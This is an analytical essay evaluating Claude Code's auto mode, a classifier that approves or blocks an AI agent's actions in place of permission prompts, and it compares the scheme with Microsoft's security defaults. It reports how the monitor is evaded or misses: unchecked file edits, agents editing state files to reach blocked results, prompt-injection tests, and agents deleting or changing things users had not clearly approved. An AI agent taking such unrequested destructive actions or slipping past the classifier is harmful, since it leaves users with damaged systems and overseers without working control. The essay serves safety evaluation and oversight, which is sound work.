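By 2026, many users no longer treated permission prompts as a real check. Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's launch figures, and 97% according to the August announcement. The high approval rate is partly justified, since most prompts concern harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. This suggests that people do read requests that are rare and matter to them.

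Others had turned the prompts off altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules.

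If a quarter of sessions skip the prompts, and dangerous commands are spread evenly over all sessions, a quarter of those commands go through even if the prompts work perfectly whenever they appear. A control that misses a fifth of dangerous commands but stays on for everyone would stop more of them.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives accounts from companies that faced this problem. These are customer stories that Anthropic chose to publish, but they show the pressure the companies were under. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving prompts, but the company thought skipping them was too dangerous. Before auto mode existed, one engineer had begun building a substitute that used a small model to approve routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person.

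### Evidence that the classifier does better than people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

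| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have caught only six more commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

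The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. But the code was not theirs, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The study also used obvious dangers, while the classifier's known weakness is judging whether the user has consented to something. Anthropic gave no false positive rate for the testers or the classifier in this study, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

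Anthropic compared real sessions, which avoids the artificial setting but has other problems. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

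Auto mode was still optional at the time, so users chose which work to do in it. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain the riskiest work and would show more serious harm even if the two methods were equally good.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic's announcement gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

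Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

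The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That average includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, so the rate on unseen attacks may be higher. Anthropic gave no new false positive rate.

Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so this test reveals very little about the classifier. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that outside researchers have since defeated auto mode's defences.

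Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show whether the blocks were correct. A false positive rate of 0.4% per call would by itself produce a block in 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls. Gusto's engineers say the blocks they saw made sense, which is better evidence, though it comes from very few people.

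### The stress test in which 81% got through

Less than two weeks after auto mode launched, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published the first independent evaluation of it, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left something important open, such as which items the agent should touch or how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of the unsafe ones went through (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

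A summary of the study, BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gives overall counts. Together with the percentages in the paper, they produce this breakdown:

| | Unsafe, allowed | Unsafe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Safe, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Actions the classifier checked | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |

Nearly half of the misses were file edits that the classifier never checked. Auto mode is built on the assumption that most dangerous actions are shell commands, but an agent can often get the same result by editing a file. The gap was widest in tasks that involved cleaning up stored files, where 92.9% of unsafe actions went through. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent instead edited the files that recorded the system's state. In November, Claude Code still automatically approved most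 edits in the working folder, although the classifier checked edits to certain protected files.

The classifier also did badly on the actions it checked. On these tasks, it blocked 30% of the unsafe actions and 32% of the safe ones, which is no better than chance. A stricter threshold would not have solved this, because it would have blocked more safe actions too.

Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests use different kinds of work. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary sessions in which someone noticed that the agent had gone too far. Ji and colleagues made every request ambiguous on purpose. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, without saying whether to include branches that coworkers are still using. This makes it hard to judge whether the user has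 consented, and the same difficulty caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

The labels are less certain for the same reason. A Claude model decided which actions were unsafe and people checked its work, but careful reviewers could disagree about some cases. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use, but good evidence that users should state exactly what the agent may delete, restart or cancel.

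Neither test shows whether auto mode is better than manual approval for ambiguous requests. A test of that would need people to review the same actions during their own work. A person who approves 97% of prompts might miss as many as the classifier did, but one who knows which branches a colleague is using could do much better.

### Who gains and who loses from the new default

At launch, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a big improvement for people who skipped all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action. Five months later it became the default for both groups. The change affects them differently:

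| How the user worked before | What the new default does |
|---|---|
| Read every prompt carefully | Replaces the user's judgment with a classifier that sometimes errs |
| Approved almost everything | Makes it more likely that something stops a dangerous command |
| Had broad rules approving commands in advance | Sets the broadest rules aside, so that the classifier checks those commands |
| Made skipping all checks the default | Changes nothing unless the user accepts an offer to switch |

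Claude Code keeps any default that a user has already chosen, though it may ask once whether to change it to auto mode. This respects the user's decision but lets the least protected users carry on as before. Careful reviewers had little reason to choose manual approval in the settings because it was already the default, so they move to auto mode unless they see the notice in their first session and switch back.

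Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and some users have built similar caution into their settings. A platform manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands. In terms of the earlier break-even calculation, these users keep stricter controls on the actions where one mistake would do the most harm.

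Anthropic also protects the setting from the agent. Claude Code ignores instructions to start in auto mode that appear in a project's own settings files, which an agent or a stranger's code could have changed. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window.

### Microsoft's security defaults

Microsoft has changed defaults for far more organisations. In October 2019 it began turning on "security defaults", a group of protections, for new business customers of its login service. These protections require people to set up a second login step, and they block older programs that cannot handle one. In May 2022 Microsoft announced it would extend them to existing customers who had never changed their security settings. Administrators received a notice and could postpone or refuse the change.

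Microsoft said at the time that more than 30 million organisations had security defaults, and that these organisations suffered 80% less account compromise than its customers as a whole. The comparison was not controlled, and organisations that joined recently probably differ from older ones in other ways. Still, a large effect is plausible because a second login step directly blocks the use of stolen passwords.

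In November 2023 Microsoft added audit mode to this approach. It announced that it would add ready-made access policies, such as one requiring a second login step for administrators, to eligible customers' accounts in "report-only" mode. Customers would have 90 days to see which logins each policy would have affected, and to adjust the policy or opt out. If a customer did nothing, Microsoft would turn the policy on.

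With DMARC, a domain owner who does nothing can stay in audit mode for years, but under Microsoft's scheme, doing nothing leads to enforcement, even if no administrator has read the reports. The reports can show who would need a second login step, but not whether that person has a working phone to complete it.

Anthropic's users got advance notice but no comparable trial on their own work. Claude Code could have run the classifier silently behind the manual prompts and compared its decisions with the user's. That would have tested people and the classifier on the same real commands, without the bias of letting users choose their mode. It would also have used computing power on checks that protected nobody. On 23 September, five days before auto mode became the default on every plan, Anthropic added an estimate of how many of a user's recent prompts auto mode could have handled. The estimate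 shows users how many interruptions they could avoid, but not whether they had approved anything the classifier would have blocked.
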